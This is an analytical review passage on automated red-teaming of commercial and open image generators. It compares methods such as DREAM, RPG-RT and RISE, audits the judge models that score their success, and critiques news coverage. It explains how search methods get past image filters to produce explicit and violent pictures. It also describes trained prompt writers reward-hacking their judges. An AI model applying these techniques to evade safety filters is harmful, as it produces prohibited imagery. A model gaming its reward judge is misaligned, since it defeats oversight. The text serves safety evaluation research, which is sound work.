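Li and colleagues generated three pictures per prompt and counted the prompt as a success if an image classifier, the Multi-headed Safety Classifier, found the specified kind of harm in at least one. Like ART's detectors, this classifier was not used in the search. The counting rule is generous. If every picture had the same chance of being a violation, a success rate of 92.2% would mean that only about 57% of the pictures were violations.

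The DREAM paper compares its method with two collections of human-written prompts and eight automated methods, including FLIRT and ART. The targets were Stable Diffusion 1.5 alone, the same model with each of four filters, and five versions of it with extra safety training or editing. The table gives the success rates for sexual images.

| Target | FLIRT | Best of the other nine | DREAM |
|---|---|---|---|
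| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 91.8% | 91.0% | 92.2% |
| Safety-tuned version CA | 26.0% | 52.0% | 76.0% |
| Safety-tuned version ESD | 17.1% | 43.3% | 72.1% |
| Safety-tuned version UCE | 48.5% | 59.9% | 89.0% |
| Safety-tuned version SafeGen | 10.2% | 61.9% | 81.6% |
| Safety-tuned version RECE | 10.7% | 52.2% | 91.3% |
| With Stable Diffusion's own image filter | 26.5% | 51.9% | 64.7% |
| With another image filter | 45.9% | 48.1% | 57.3% |
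| With a text filter | 8.5% | 48.3% | 62.3% |
| With a filter for keywords and gibberish | 44.6% | 59.1% | 67.4% |

On the unprotected model, DREAM succeeded about as often as FLIRT, but its prompts were much more varied, with a similarity to one another of 0.50, compared with 0.77 for FLIRT's. DREAM had the higher success rate when the generator had some protection. For violent images, it had the highest success rate on every target except the one with the text filter, where it reached 42.5% and another method reached 46.4%.

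The comparison favors DREAM, which trained separately on each target, while the human-written collections were the same for every target. ART succeeded only 14.9% of the time on the unprotected model, but its prompts are supposed to look harmless, and DREAM's don't have to.

Combining a text filter with an image filter lowered DREAM's success rate considerably, to 52.8%. Li and colleagues also used their own success classifier as a filter and had three of the authors judge the pictures that got through. DREAM succeeded with 43.3% of its prompts when the filter was set to wrongly block 1% of acceptable pictures, and with 16.7% when it was set to wrongly block 5%. All the figures in this test are multiples of one thirtieth, so the sample may have been as small as 30 prompts.

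Li and colleagues tested DREAM on the same four commercial services as FLIRT, again without training it on them. By their own ratings, 57.9% of DREAM's prompts succeeded on Ideogram, 55.7% on DeepAI, 35.7% on Midjourney and 32.3% on DALL·E 3, compared with 2.8% to 30.6% for FLIRT's prompts. DALL·E 3 accepted 60.8% of all requests and delivered pictures for 47.9%, and the raters saw a violation for 32.3%.

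*RISE*, a September 2026 paper by researchers at the company White Circle, reused 2,048 prompts that Li and colleagues had released. Only 0.8% succeeded on DALL·E 3, down from 32.3%, and none succeeded on the newer GPT-Image-2. The drop may be partly due to *RISE*'s stricter definition of a violation, or to any changes OpenAI made to DALL·E 3's filters in the meantime. The test shows that an old set of prompts may be of little use against a current system. It doesn't show how well DREAM would do if it trained on that system, because the White Circle researchers didn't train it on either product.

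### What happens when the filter gets stricter

A model trained on an easy target can succeed against a harder one only if something it learned applies to both. *RISE* tested this with two other training methods on a single generator, FLUX.2-klein-9B, guarded by OpenAI's moderation model, which scores each picture for sexual content. The system blocks any picture that scores above a threshold, and *RISE* changed only this threshold, from a lenient 0.85 to a strict 0.05.

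One method imitated feedback-guided prompt iteration. The other was Curiosity, the reinforcement-learning method that ART had used for comparison. The table gives the share of individual pictures that a judge rated as violating the policy. The researchers had checked this judge against human labels, and its scores also served as the training reward for some of the prompt writers.

| Prompt writer | Trained and tested with the lenient threshold | Trained lenient, tested strict | Trained and tested strict |
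|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 2.5% | Not reported | Not reported |
| Feedback-guided, original reward | 2.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Feedback-guided, checked judge as reward | 8.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Curiosity, checked judge as reward | 13.0% | 0% | 0% |

With the better reward, both methods clearly learned something under the lenient threshold. An 8.3% chance per picture would be about 23% by DREAM's best-of-three rule. But these gains disappeared under the stricter threshold, although the generator was the same. The models had apparently learned to produce pictures that scored between 0.05 and 0.85, which the lenient filter allowed and the strict one blocked. *RISE*'s own search, which doesn't train a model, did find some violations on the strict system.

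Training directly with the strict threshold failed because almost no prompt earned a reward. Reinforcement learning makes a prompt more likely if it did better than others in the same round, so when every prompt scores zero, the program has no information about how to change the weights.

A hypothetical training run of 300 rounds with 32 pictures each would produce 9,600 pictures. At the untrained model's 2.5% success rate under the lenient threshold, about 240 of them would be successes the model could learn from. If the strict threshold lowered the rate to one in 10,000, the run would produce about one success on average, with a 38% chance of none. A single success can also mislead the training, because the model has only one prompt to imitate and may start repeating it. A novelty term doesn't solve this problem, because it rewards unusual prompts whether or not they are closer to working.

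Human-written seed prompts can supply the missing successes, but the model may then learn little beyond the seeds. With the strict threshold, seeds produced a few violations, which *RISE* attributes mostly to the seeds themselves. *RISE* found a similar problem in a third method, from *Red-Teaming Text-to-Image Systems by Rule-based Preference Modeling* (Cao, Miao and colleagues, 2025). This method can start training without successes, but on DALL·E 3 its prompts mostly recombined pieces of its 33 seeds. When the White Circle researchers replaced these with simpler seeds, the method found no violations.

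*RISE* did not test GenBreak, whose first stage of training is meant to provide the early successes that reinforcement learning needs. It is not yet known whether that stage is enough under a strict threshold. DREAM's graded score might also help, because it can reward a picture that comes closer to a violation. But DREAM receives a black image whenever a filter blocks a request, so a near miss gets the same image as a hopeless attempt. The White Circle researchers describe their versions of the other methods as best efforts, since some of the originals depend on private training data or carefully chosen seeds.

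A developer testing its own system can inspect the blocked pictures and read the filter's exact scores, so it can tell a picture that narrowly failed from one that was never close. Li and colleagues assume that the tester owns the system, but they designed DREAM to work without such access. In one experiment, they gave DREAM some knowledge of the target's keyword filter. It then came close to its best performance within 150 training steps instead of 280, but its final success rate rose only from 60.2% to 63.4%.

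## How a violation is counted: the 2026 audit of automated judges

Every success rate so far depends on a judge, and when people checked the judges, the rates usually fell. FLIRT's rate on one generator fell from about half to 5%. In September 2026, *RISE* compared the verdicts of judges used in earlier work with hand labels for about 1,300 pictures, then reran several earlier methods and scored the results again. The comparison of judges is convincing, but the reruns are harder to interpret, partly because the methods count success in different ways.

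### Labelling the pictures

The pictures came from several image generators, most of them commercial, and from different stages of the researchers' own tests. Labellers marked each picture as no or weak violation, borderline, or explicit violation. Only explicit violations count, so a judge that flags a borderline picture makes an error. Three or four members of the research team labelled each picture in the main sets, without detailed rules or examples.

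They often disagreed. *RISE* measures this with Fleiss' kappa, which compares the labellers' agreement with the agreement that chance would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{P - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here $P$ is the share of pairs of labellers who gave a picture the same label, averaged over all pictures. $P_e$ is the share we would expect if everyone picked labels at random in the overall proportions. Perfect agreement gives 1, and chance agreement gives 0.

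Suppose 60% of all labels are "no violation", 20% "borderline" and 20% "explicit". Labellers choosing at random at these rates would agree in 0.6² + 0.2² + 0.2² = 44% of pairs. If they agree in 72% of pairs, kappa is (0.72 − 0.44) / (1 − 0.44) = 0.5.

For nudity, kappa was between 0.46 and 0.57, depending on the generator. On DALL·E 3 pictures from other categories, it was 0.38 for self-injury, 0.37 for graphic violence, 0.34 for suicide and 0.24 for hate. With the proportions in the example, a kappa of 0.24 means that two people agree 57% of the time, which is not much better than chance. A judge can't match such labels well because the people who made them often disagree. This is one reason *RISE* compares attack methods only on nudity.

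### Five judges on the same pictures

The researchers gave Gemini 2.5 Flash, a vision-language model from Google, written criteria for a violation and compared it with four judges from earlier work. Two of those judges, NudeNet and Q16, also scored Seed2Harvest's pictures. The other two were CLIP-NSFW, a small classifier for sexual content, and InternVL2, an open vision-language model. The table gives precision and recall for nudity.

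| Generator | Violations among labelled pictures | Gemini | InternVL2 | NudeNet | CLIP-NSFW | Q16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 | 53 of 189 | 67% / 70% | 35% / 79% | 67% / 8% | 25% / 11% | 27% / 57% |
| GPT-Image-2 | 21 of 64 | 68% / 71% | 33% / 95% | 71% / 24% | 63% / 57% | 80% / 19% |
| Nano Banana Pro | 26 of 164 | 51% / 73% | 19% / 88% | 60% / 12% | 23% / 27% | 16% / 81% |
| Nano Banana 2 | 22 of 87 | 56% / 91% | 29% / 95% | 17% / 5% | 28% / 77% | 22% / 9% |
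| Leonardo.ai | 137 of 258 | 87% / 76% | 70% / 83% | 88% / 55% | 70% / 95% | 58% / 87% |

On DALL·E 3, InternVL2 finds about 16 of 20 true violations (79%), but only 35% of its flags are correct. It raises about 45 flags in total, and 29 of them are false alarms. A researcher who relied on it would report more than twice as many violations as there were.

NudeNet, by contrast, flagged too few pictures. It raised about six flags on the DALL·E 3 pictures, four of them correct, and missed the other 49 violations. In this set, 28% of the pictures were violations. Counting each judge's flags would have given 63% for InternVL2, 3% for NudeNet and 29% for Gemini. A third of Gemini's flags were wrong and it missed three in ten violations, but these errors nearly cancelled out in the total.

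The older judges did much better on Leonardo.ai, a commercial service that let far more violations through. CLIP-NSFW and InternVL2 came close to Gemini there. One likely reason is that strict image filters remove the obvious violations before anyone can label them. The remaining violations are ones that automated detectors tend to miss, and a judge that works like the filter will miss them too.

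The comparison favors Gemini in several ways. The researchers revised Gemini's criteria after looking at false alarms in pilot runs, and chose its threshold using human labels. The older judges kept the thresholds from the papers that had used them, and were not designed to separate "explicit" from "borderline". The researchers also chose many of the nudity pictures by their Gemini scores, taking more from the high end. Violations that Gemini scores low are therefore probably underrepresented, which makes its measured recall higher than it would be on a random sample.

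Using a large model as the judge doesn't guarantee a good result either. In a separate test on 582 pictures, GPT-4.1 refused to judge 242, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused or failed on 261. Raising Gemini's threshold from 0.7 to 0.8 increased its precision from 70% to 95% but cut its recall from 84% to 39%. With that change, the share of pictures it would report as violations falls from about 45% to about 15%, compared with a true share of 37%.

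The most extreme judge in *RISE* is one of *ART*'s detectors, which flagged all or nearly all the pictures in every DALL·E 3 set. *ART*'s any-of-six rule would have given a violation rate close to 100% on these sets. But no detector was nearly as sensitive in *ART*'s own experiment on Stable Diffusion 1.5. Either this detector makes mistakes unusually often on the pictures in *RISE*, many of which resemble violations, or the researchers ran it with different settings.

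### Precision also depends on the pictures

An independent comparison supports part of this, finding that older detectors miss many violations and that a large vision-language model can do much better. Jin, Weng and colleagues (2025) ran seven image judges on 6,000 harmless and 5,439 harmful pictures that people had checked, as part of *JailbreakDiffBench*, a public test for guardrails and attacks. GPT-4o found 86% of the harmful pictures and wrongly flagged 2.9% of the harmless ones. The multi-headed classifier that Li and colleagues used to score DREAM found 54% of the harmful pictures, Q16 found 41%, and OpenAI's moderation service found 4%.

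The two studies got different results on false alarms. In *JailbreakDiffBench*, Q16 wrongly flagged 6.4% of the harmless pictures, which works out to a precision of 85%. In *RISE*, its precision on DALL·E 3 was 27%. The harmless pictures in *JailbreakDiffBench* came from prompts selected as benign, so most were probably easy to recognise. Those in *RISE* came largely from failed attempts to produce a violation, so many would have looked like one.

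Precision also falls when violations are rare. InternVL2 wrongly flagged about 78 of the 136 DALL·E 3 pictures that weren't violations, or 57%. At the same error rates, in a set of 1,000 pictures with only 10 violations, it would find 8 violations and raise 568 false alarms, so its precision would be 1.4% instead of 35%. The real figure would probably be higher, since ordinary output contains more plainly harmless pictures. Even so, precision measured on one set can't be used to correct a success rate measured on another.

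### How a prompt writer learns to please its judge

A faulty judge does more damage when its verdicts also guide the search. Suppose a judge for nudity often misclassifies smooth sand dunes as skin. At first, 1% of the prompts describe dunes, and the judge wrongly flags 60% of the resulting pictures. The other prompts produce real violations 3% of the time, and the judge flags them all. Training then shifts the shares of the two kinds of prompt as in the earlier example of hospitals and kitchens, with the judge's flags counting as failures.

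After three rounds, 99% of the prompts describe dunes. The measured success rate has risen from 3.6% to 59%, as the training was set up to achieve, but the true rate has fallen from 3% to 0.04%. Researchers call this reward hacking, and it can happen in any search that uses the judge's verdicts, including one that only swaps examples in a helper prompt.

This may explain an apparent inconsistency in NudeNet's results. It flagged far too few of the labelled DALL·E 3 pictures, but when the researchers reran RPG-RT, the method from *Red-Teaming Text-to-Image Systems by Rule-based Preference Modeling*, NudeNet found successes where Gemini found almost none. RPG-RT uses NudeNet both to train its prompt writer and to grade the results. A detector that flags too few pictures overall can still wrongly flag certain kinds, and the training steers the prompt writer toward those.

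Using Gemini as the judge during training raised the share of RPG-RT's requests that produced a violation on DALL·E 3 from 0.3% to 1.7%. Curiosity's 13.0% under the lenient filter also depended on this change, since its original reward had led to no violations. But Gemini also graded these results, so some of the gain could again come from the judge's errors. In the researchers' own search on DALL·E 3, people confirmed only just over half of the prompts that Gemini had counted as successful.

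Using a separate judge for the final grading, as *ART* and DREAM do, removes the direct incentive, but it is less reliable if the two judges make the same mistakes. People can also check a sample of the final pictures. The sample has to come from the end of the search because the judge's precision may have dropped since the start.

### One picture, three pictures or thirty

Counting prompts instead of pictures raises the success rate even with a perfect judge, as the earlier example of four pictures per prompt showed. If each picture has a probability $p$ of being a violation, and a prompt succeeds when at least one of its $k$ pictures is a violation, then

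$$\text{rate per prompt} = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

A 5% chance per picture therefore becomes 14.3% per prompt with three pictures (as in *RISE* and DREAM), 22.6% with five (as in *ART*), and 78.5% with thirty.

The formula assumes that every picture has the same chance of being a violation, but violations tend to cluster on certain prompts. In one of the reruns, with 75 prompts and apparently five pictures for each, 2.9% of the pictures were violations. The formula predicts that 13.7% of the prompts would produce at least one violation, but only 6.7% did, because a few prompts produced most of the violations. Researchers can't reliably convert between per-picture and per-prompt rates, so they should publish both.

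Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Red Teaming for Text-to-Image Models through Feedback-Guided Prompt Iteration*, combined several generous rules for counting a success. Five detectors judged each picture, and an alarm from any one of them was enough. In the main experiments, each prompt had five pictures, and the prompt writer could revise a failed prompt up to three times. If the same rules applied on DALL·E 3, one run could include four prompts and twenty pictures. If the detectors together raised a false alarm on 5% of pictures, up to 64% of runs would then count as successes even if no picture contained a violation. The paper reports success in 120 of 140 runs on DALL·E 3, or 85.7%.

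That figure covers seven categories, from hate to illegal activity. On the 433 labelled DALL·E 3 pictures outside the nudity category, *RISE* found that this group of detectors had a precision of 24% and a recall of 66%. This suggests that many of the original experiment's 120 successes may have been false alarms, although *RISE* used different pictures.

The unit of counting also affects a correction in *RISE*. Outside the nudity category, checking every flagged picture would have taken too long, so *RISE* mostly multiplied the success rate based on Gemini's flags by Gemini's precision. For hate on DALL·E 3, this reduced the rate from 69.9% to 32.9%. But the 47% precision is calculated per picture, while the success rate is calculated per prompt, and each prompt has three pictures. If Gemini flags two pictures from the same prompt, and each flag independently has a 47% chance of being right,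 there is a 72% chance that at least one is right. The correction also ignores the violations that Gemini missed. Both effects would make the corrected rate too low.

### Scoring the earlier methods again

In the main reruns, the researchers trained each prompt writer with its usual kind of judge, then had Gemini score the same output.

| Method | Target | Success by its usual judge | Success by Gemini |
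|---|---|---|---|
| Curiosity | FLUX.2-klein-9B, lenient filter | 100% | 0% |
| Feedback-guided prompt iteration | FLUX.2-klein-9B, lenient filter | 55 of 75 prompts (73.3%) | 5 of 75 prompts (6.7%) |
| RPG-RT | DALL·E 3 | 17 of 33 prompts (52%) | 3 pictures from 990 requests (0.3%) |

The second row is the clearest because both figures count the same 75 prompts. Gemini classified at most one in eleven of the successes as violations. It misses some violations, but its recall is around 70 to 90%, so it can't have missed most of them. Curiosity had apparently learned to trigger its detector every time without producing any picture that met the stricter criteria.

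The RPG-RT row makes the drop from 52% to 0.3% look much larger than it was, because the first figure counts prompts and the second counts pictures. Gemini flagged three pictures, which can come from at most three prompts, so the success rate by prompt fell from 52% to 9% or less. Counting pictures, NudeNet must have flagged at least 17, one for each successful prompt, compared with Gemini's three. Either way, Gemini confirmed less than a fifth of the successes, which is still a serious problem for NudeNet as a judge.

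The original RPG-RT paper reported a success rate of 31.33% on DALL·E 3. That was 94 of 300 pictures, thirty for each of ten prompts, so like the 0.3%, it is a share of pictures. But the two experiments differ in almost every other way. The White Circle researchers didn't have the ten original prompts, for example, so they used 33 others from the paper's published seeds. *RISE* doesn't report how many pictures NudeNet flagged in the rerun. If that number was close to 17, the rerun was far less successful than the original even by the original standard, and the judge explains only a small part of the difference.

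Other reruns failed for reasons unrelated to the judge. SneakyPrompt, PGJ and MACPrompt each rewrite one prompt at a time. On open models, the researchers reproduced their published success rates to within four percentage points. On DALL·E 3, all three scored zero, by their own judges and by human review. A faulty reproduction seems unlikely because the code worked on open models. However, PGJ and MACPrompt had to use a different language model because the original ones now refuse such requests. DALL·E 3 may have become stricter since the original tests.

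*RISE* also tested the original *ART* models against FLUX.2-klein with a strict filter and found no confirmed violations. This doesn't contradict *ART*'s published rates, which came from open models without filters. It suggests that *ART*'s two trained models are of little use against a strictly filtered system, though *RISE* doesn't say how many prompts it tried.

### How much a zero proves

A result of zero leaves room for a rate above zero. If the true success rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no success in $n$ independent tests is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that a zero can't rule out at the usual 95% confidence level. For 75 tests,

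$$(1-p)^{75} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx 3.9\%$$

A handy shortcut is to divide 3 by the number of tests, which gives 4% here.

This matters for the strict-filter tests, where the feedback-guided method succeeded on none of its 75 prompts. The researchers' search succeeded with about 4.8% of its prompts on the same system, as judged by Gemini. If the feedback-guided method had the same success rate, it would fail on all 75 prompts about 2.6% of the time. The difference is probably real, but 75 prompts are barely enough to show it, and the two methods generated different numbers of images per prompt.

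The other zeros differ in how strongly they support a low violation rate. *RISE* tested a method called JANUS with three sets of 40 seed prompts, and a zero on 40 tests is compatible with a rate of up to 7%. SneakyPrompt's zero came from about 200 prompts, which puts the upper limit at 1.5%. DREAM's 2,048 published prompts produced no violation on GPT-Image-2, so the upper limit is about 0.15%, at least for that fixed set of prompts.

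Small positive counts are uncertain too. Five successes in 75 prompts give a rate of 6.7%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 3% to 15%. The judges' scores have similar margins. NudeNet found four of 53 violations on DALL·E 3, so its true recall could be anywhere from 3% to 18%. On Nano Banana 2, it found one of 22. *RISE* gives NudeNet's recall on well-guarded systems as 4 to 8% in its introduction, but 5 to 24% in its table. These samples show that NudeNet misses most violations on well-guarded systems, but they are too small to rank those systems by its recall.

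### Is the audit fair to the earlier work?

For their best-effort reruns, the researchers rebuilt the feedback-guided method from its description because they had no usable code or training data, although Xu and colleagues state that both are publicly available. They ran this version only on FLUX.2-klein, so they did not directly test the 85.7% reported for DALL·E 3. For RPG-RT, they used the public code and measured a 75% success rate on an open model with extra safety steering, close to the published 77%. A mistake in the code is therefore a less likely explanation for RPG-RT's poor result on DALL·E 3.

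The White Circle researchers also have an interest in the outcome, because the same paper presents a rival method that looks better when earlier methods score close to zero, and their own team supplied the labels. But they held their main results for nudity to the same strict standard and had people confirm each success, which roughly halved several of their own success rates. Labels from outsiders who didn't know which method had produced each picture would be better evidence.

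A weak automated judge can't explain every drop. DREAM's drop on DALL·E 3 must have other causes, because people had rated the original pictures.

The attack tests in *JailbreakDiffBench* provide more independent evidence. Jin and colleagues put a prompt filter and an image filter around several open generators and submitted 400 prompts per attack. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, 57% of the prompts from Deng and Chen's prompt-rewriting attack got past both filters, but GPT-4o judged only 8.25% to be harmful successes, and people confirmed 8.0%. For PGJ, the figures were 51.75%, 5.75% and 5.5%. Rewriting often removes the harm along with the suspicious words, so a paper that counts every prompt that passes the filters as a success could overstate the danger by a factor of seven to nine.

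GPT-4o was a far more precise judge here than Gemini was on the commercial systems. People confirmed nearly everything it flagged, so an automated judge can work well when the cases are clear enough. But the human figure is no higher than GPT-4o's for any attack on any generator, which suggests that people checked only the pictures GPT-4o had flagged. If so, any violations it missed were not counted.

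The same benchmark found errors in the prompts that researchers start from. When annotators relabelled I2P, a widely used collection that also supplied RPG-RT's prompts for nudity, they classified 36.3% of its 4,703 prompts as safe or irrelevant. Some of these may be implicitly adversarial, but if many of the others are unlikely to cause a violation, they lower the success rate of any method tested on the full collection, whichever judge scores the pictures.

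Nobody can rerun the 2025 version of a commercial product after its owner has changed it, but the original pictures would still allow a fair test of the judges. If RPG-RT's developers kept their 300 pictures from DALL·E 3, independent labellers could label them in an afternoon and count how many of the 94 reported successes were violations.

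## RISE: testing commercial image generators in 2026

The White Circle researchers who audited the judges also built a search called RISE and ran it against commercial image generators. RISE improves general strategies, written instructions that a language model can turn into many different prompts, whereas most of the systems described so far revise individual prompts or train a model to write them. It got all four commercial systems in the main results to produce explicit nudity, and people confirmed the successes by eye. White Circle later tested newer models from Google and OpenAI, and both did worse than their predecessors.

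### Searching for strategies instead of prompts

The developer in the earlier example suspects that a generator draws the same kind of person whenever the prompt leaves the gender open. A search that edits prompts might change "a nurse writing notes" to "a nurse writing notes at night". A search for strategies might try the instruction "show one person in a work uniform", which the prompt writer can turn into prompts about a nurse, a pilot, a chef or a firefighter. If the images for several of these prompts mostly show one gender, the developer has learned something about how the generator draws people in uniform in general.

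One round of RISE works like this:

1. The prompt writer receives a strategy and a few short descriptions of scenes, and writes prompts that follow the strategy.
2. The program sends each prompt to the target system three times.
3. Gemini scores each picture from 0 to 1 according to how clearly it violates the policy, and explains the score. A blocked request scores 0.
4. The program combines these results into one score for the strategy.
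5. A language model reads the strategy, the prompts, the scores and the explanations, then writes a revised strategy for the next round.

The search doesn't change any model's weights. Seed2Harvest also gave its prompt writers strategies, but people wrote those strategies beforehand and the program never revised them.

Strategies are useful when a system blocks almost everything. When the researchers collected training data for their version of feedback-guided prompt iteration, 1,444 requests to FLUX.2-klein with the lenient filter produced 51 pictures that Gemini counted as violations. With the strict filter, 1,550 requests produced only three.

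Suppose a promising idea leads to a violation in 3% of pictures. A search that tries the idea in a single prompt and draws three pictures has a 9% chance of seeing a violation, so it will usually abandon the idea. Trying ten prompts based on the idea, with three pictures each, raises the chance to 60%. This takes ten times as many requests, but a success is now evidence for an idea that the search can reuse in other scenes.

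### Why the few best results count

The average score of all a strategy's prompts can mislead the program when it decides which strategies to develop further. In an invented example, strategy A produces twelve tame pictures that pass every filter and score 0.3 each. Strategy B has nine of its twelve prompts blocked, but the other three score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7.

| | Average of all twelve prompts | Average of the best three |
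|---|---|---|
| Strategy A | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Strategy B | 0.20 | 0.80 |

Ranking strategies by their overall average would discard B, although only B has found a weakness. When a system blocks most attempts, the average mainly measures how often requests get through, which favors strategies that make harmless requests. RISE therefore ranks each strategy by its few best prompts.

The researchers tested this choice on FLUX.2-klein with the strict filter. When the program ranked strategies by their five best prompts, Gemini judged 2.87% of all prompts successful. The rate was 2.4% with the best three and 0.92% with the average of all prompts. The difference between three and five may be chance, because three repeats of a larger search on the same system had a standard deviation of 0.41 percentage points. The drop to 0.92% is much larger than that.

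Ranking strategies by their best results also rewards those that benefit from the judge's mistakes. If a strategy never produces a violation but Gemini wrongly gives a high score to 5% of its pictures, then with twelve prompts and three pictures for each, there is an 84% chance that at least one prompt gets a high score and a 24% chance that at least three do. Counting the best three is therefore safer than counting only the best one, but a search that compares many strategies will still keep some that scored well only because of the judge's mistakes. This may help explain why people confirmed only 44% of the prompts that Gemini had counted as successes while RISE was developing strategies against DALL·E 3.

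### What else the search depends on

RISE could also get stuck on one idea, as FLIRT did when its examples became near-copies of each other. To prevent this, the researchers adapted ShinkaEvolve, a system for improving computer programs. It develops several separate populations of candidates, so each can pursue a different idea. The program occasionally moves a strategy from one population to another, but never a population's best one, because copies of it could soon take over every population. When the researchers removed this exchange, the success rate fell from 2.87% to 0.56%.

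In another experiment, the researchers used the same search to improve individual prompts instead of strategies. The success rate fell from 3.67% to 0.9%, and the prompts contained about half as many different word pairs per attempt. The researchers think that writing a strategy first and a prompt second gives the language model two chances to vary its output. They also point out that the score for a single prompt is based on three pictures, so it is noisier than the score for a strategy. The experiment doesn't show how much each explanation contributes.

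The search also depends on human guidance. When the researchers replaced their starting strategy with a bare instruction and removed their guidelines for revising strategies, the success rate fell to 0.3%. Which model wrote the prompts mattered much less. Three other open models had success rates of 2.8% to 3.3%, compared with 3.67% for the usual one.

Training the prompt writer on the results of the search did not improve the public model used in the main experiments. It raised a private model's success rate on FLUX.2-klein from 3.91% to 6.82%, but on DALL·E 3 the trained version reached 5.35% and the untrained one 6.19%. The difference on DALL·E 3 is small enough to be chance, but there is no sign that the gain on FLUX.2-klein carried over. Similarly, the prompt writers trained under a lenient filter failed under a strict one.

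### Results for nudity

Against commercial generators, RISE first used 2,500 requests to develop strategies. It then stopped changing them and made another 1,500 requests with the best five, giving more requests to those that kept producing high scores. The table gives the share of prompts for which at least one of three requests led to a violation, first by Gemini's count and then after people checked the pictures.

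| Generator | Developing strategies: Gemini | Developing strategies: confirmed | Final stage: Gemini | Final stage: confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 | 11.84% | 5.16% | 24.44% | 13.33% |
| Nano Banana 2 | 10.28% | 5.72% | 15.80% | 9.47% |
| GPT-Image-2 | 2.32% | 1.52% | 5.06% | 3.27% |
| Leonardo.ai | 46.10% | 40.1% | Not run | Not run |

The confirmed rates are the most reliable, though they may be slightly low. If people checked only the pictures that Gemini flagged, the count leaves out any violations that Gemini missed.

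The researchers don't give margins of error for these rates. At three requests per prompt, the final stage covered about 500 prompts per generator. That sample size gives 95% confidence intervals of roughly 11% to 17% for DALL·E 3, 7% to 12% for Nano Banana 2 and 2% to 5% for GPT-Image-2. The real uncertainty is larger, because the prompts for each generator came from only five strategies and another run might have found better or worse ones. GPT-Image-2 was clearly harder to break than the other two, but the difference between DALL·E 3 and Nano Banana 2 could be due to chance.

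A rate per prompt also makes the systems look weaker than a rate per request would. On DALL·E 3, the share of requests that led to a violation lies between 4.4%, if each successful prompt produced one violation in its three tries, and 13.3%, if all three tries produced one. The final stage needed about 22 requests for each successful prompt on DALL·E 3, 32 on Nano Banana 2 and 92 on GPT-Image-2, in addition to the 2,500 requests used to develop the strategies.

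Counting requests also allows a fairer comparison with RPG-RT, the rule-based method from the previous section. When RPG-RT was trained with Gemini as its judge, 1.7% of its requests to DALL·E 3 produced a violation. By Gemini's count, at least 8.1% of RISE's requests produced one in the final stage, nearly five times RPG-RT's rate. Comparing RISE's 24.44% per prompt with RPG-RT's 1.7% per request would exaggerate the difference to about fourteen times.

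### Other kinds of harm

The researchers also searched for four other kinds of prohibited pictures. In each cell below, the first figure is Gemini's success rate and the second is that rate multiplied by Gemini's precision, except for self-injury on DALL·E 3, where people checked every flagged picture.

| Generator | Hate | Self-injury | Suicide | Graphic violence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 | 69.9% / 32.9% | 1.8% / 0.9% | 21.4% / 10.1% | 10.1% / 5.4% |
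| GPT-Image-2 | 51.7% / 31.0% | 14.3% / 11.2% | 12.3% / 7.4% | 38.1% / 19.1% |
| Nano Banana 2 | 33.6% / 21.3% | 50.5% / 47.0% | 15.0% / 9.0% | 54.9% / 20.9% |

DALL·E 3 had the highest confirmed rate of the three for nudity but by far the lowest for self-injury, at 0.9% compared with 47.0% for Nano Banana 2. A generator's result in one category is therefore a poor guide to its safety in another. A different language model wrote the prompts for self-injury and violence on DALL·E 3, but the researchers switched to it because the usual one had found too few violations, so the switch is unlikely to explain DALL·E 3's low rates.

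The adjusted figures are rough estimates. For hate and suicide on the two newer generators, one person labelled 30 of the flagged pictures from each run. In the GPT-Image-2 hate sample, 60% were real violations, but with only 30 pictures, the true share among all flagged pictures could be anywhere from about 42% to 75%. That uncertainty alone means the adjusted rate of 31.0% could be anywhere from 22% to 39%.

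The violations that Gemini missed could change the figures even more. In the labelled set for suicide on DALL·E 3, Gemini found only 37% of the violations. Dividing the adjusted 10.1% by this recall would give about 27%, but this is a rough figure because the rate counts prompts instead of pictures.

Verdicts in these categories also depend on context, since the objects around a red liquid can make it look like blood or like paint. Still, the researchers report that people confirmed some violations in every category on every generator.

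### What the 13% refers to

News reports generalized the highest of these results to OpenAI or to image generators as a whole. Infobae wrote that OpenAI's image generators produced explicit content in 13% of attempts, and Diario Popular's *investigadores lograron que el generador de imágen de OpenAI creara desnudos* gave the same figure. Watson's *Forscher knacken Nacktbild-Sperren von OpenAI und Google* listed DALL·E 3, GPT-Image-2 and Nano Banana 2 together and reported success in around 13% of attempts.

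The figure applies only to DALL·E 3, a model from 2023. The confirmed rate for GPT-Image-2, the newest OpenAI model in the study, was 3.27%, about a quarter as high. GPT-Image-2 also had a successor by September, when Journal du Net's *GPT-Image 2.5 vs Nano Banana 2* (2026) compared the newer model with Google's generator. DALL·E 3 may no longer have been available by then, since OpenAI planned to switch it off on May 12, according to takoekino.pro's *GPT Image 2 от OpenAI против Nano Banana 2 от Google* (2026).

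The word "attempts" is also misleading, because each prompt behind the 13% was given three tries. The prompts also came from the five strategies that had worked best after thousands of requests. EURweb attributed the rate to DALL·E 3 and pointed out that the percentages don't show how likely everyday users are to encounter explicit pictures.

The articles also understate the skill and equipment that such a test takes. Infobae reported that White Circle used publicly accessible models and needed no cutting-edge infrastructure, and Watson added that deep expertise was not strictly necessary. The search did not require the most capable language models, but White Circle ran its prompt writer on four H200 graphics cards, which are expensive data-centre hardware, and the success rate fell almost to zero when the researchers removed their own guidance. Building such a system from scratch would therefore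 take expertise, although copying the finished one would not.

### Newer models, higher rates

White Circle then tested two newer models, Nano Banana 2.1 and GPT-Image-2.5-Flare. TechRadar's *I tested Google Gemini's new Nano Banana 2.1 image generator against ChatGPT* treats Nano Banana 2.1 and ChatGPT Images 2.5 as Google's and OpenAI's rival products in October 2026, so this test is better evidence about recent systems than the 13% figure. EURweb, relying on a report by Startup Fortune, gives the following success rates for nudity, again with three pictures per prompt.

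| Company | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Nano Banana 2: 9.5% | Nano Banana 2.1: 20.7% |
| OpenAI | GPT-Image-2: 3.3% | GPT-Image-2.5-Flare: 7.8% |

Both rates more than doubled. If each test again covered about 500 prompts, the choice of prompts alone would be very unlikely to produce differences this large.

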